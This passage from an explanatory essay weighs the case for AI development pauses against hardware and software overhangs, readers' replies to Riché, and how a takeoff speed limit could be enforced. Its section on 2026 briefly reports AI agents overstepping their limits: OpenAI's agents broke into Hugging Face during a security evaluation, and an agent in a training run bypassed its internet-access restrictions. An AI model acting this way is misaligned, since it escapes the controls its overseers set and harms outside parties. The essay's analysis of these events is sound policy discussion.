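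One reader of the essay on OpenAI's strategy guessed that a pause gains six months now but loses three later, because hardware keeps improving during it, which speeds up progress afterwards. Another guessed that a month during takeoff is worth ten earlier months for alignment research. Together, these guesses imply that a pause gains six ordinary months and loses the equivalent of thirty. The pause would be worthwhile if a takeoff month were worth less than two ordinary ones. The first reader added that after a pause, people would reach dangerous capabilities knowing less, because some of what they learn by improving AI helps them make it safe.

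A limit on speed during takeoff adds time when it is probably most valuable. It would also make Riché's trade-off much less important. At 0.5 OOMs a month, using up the remaining 12 OOMs takes two years in every row of the first table, whichever pool they come from.

The split of remaining progress between software and spending would still affect how easy a later speed limit was to enforce. Inspectors can count chips and see data centres, but a company that already has enough chips could use up a software overhang with little outward sign. A software pause therefore makes the limit easier to break, because it leaves more of the remaining progress in software, while a cap on computers leaves more of it in spending, which governments can watch. This is a reason to prefer the cap even for someone who doubts Riché's numbers.

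Another reader replied to Riché that technical constraints determine the speed of takeoff only when nobody controls it, and that people could choose to go orders of magnitude slower than is feasible. The reader thought a pause and strong coordination might help secure that control. A pause before takeoff could then be useful even if it raised the peak feasible speed, because governments and companies would already have the agreements and inspectors needed for a speed limit.

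This kind of control is far from assured. Carlsmith thinks that political will could change dramatically once AI starts to transform the world, but he sees several ways restraint could make people less safe. An early pause might also use up the political will for a later one if people came to see the first one as pointless.

### What AI companies stopped in 2026

AI companies have since paused some of their own work, though for reasons unrelated to overhangs. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, September 2026) reports that OpenAI responded by pausing some reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. *Improving our alignment and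 security efforts* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports that Anthropic, after incidents of its own, halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI announced a broader pause in September, after an agent in a training run bypassed restrictions on its internet access. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026) reports that the pause covered other training and evaluation of the company's most capable models, as well as running them with tools. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident of its additional safeguards. By November, Epoch AI listed a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, so the pause didn't delay new models for long.

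Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a more lasting slowdown in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (ANI news agency, September 2026) lists the proposal's three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the first, which OpenAI promised to match. Evaluators could help enforce a speed limit, but their presence alone doesn't slow development.

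Some advocates of a pause have become more cautious even as one has come to look more likely. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a post published after the Hugging Face attack, describes how its writer supported a pause but became warier after discussing it with a contributor to Anima Labs.

None of these events tests Riché's claim. The companies stopped particular training runs, evaluations and uses of their models, but chip purchases and much of their research could continue, and rivals weren't bound by the pauses. Even if OpenAI had stopped all software progress for two weeks, it would have lost only about 0.02 OOMs of progress at the recent pace. In the invented example, that would raise the opening speed of a takeoff by about 0.05 OOMs a year with the same number of researchers, which is far too little to detect even if a takeoff had followed.
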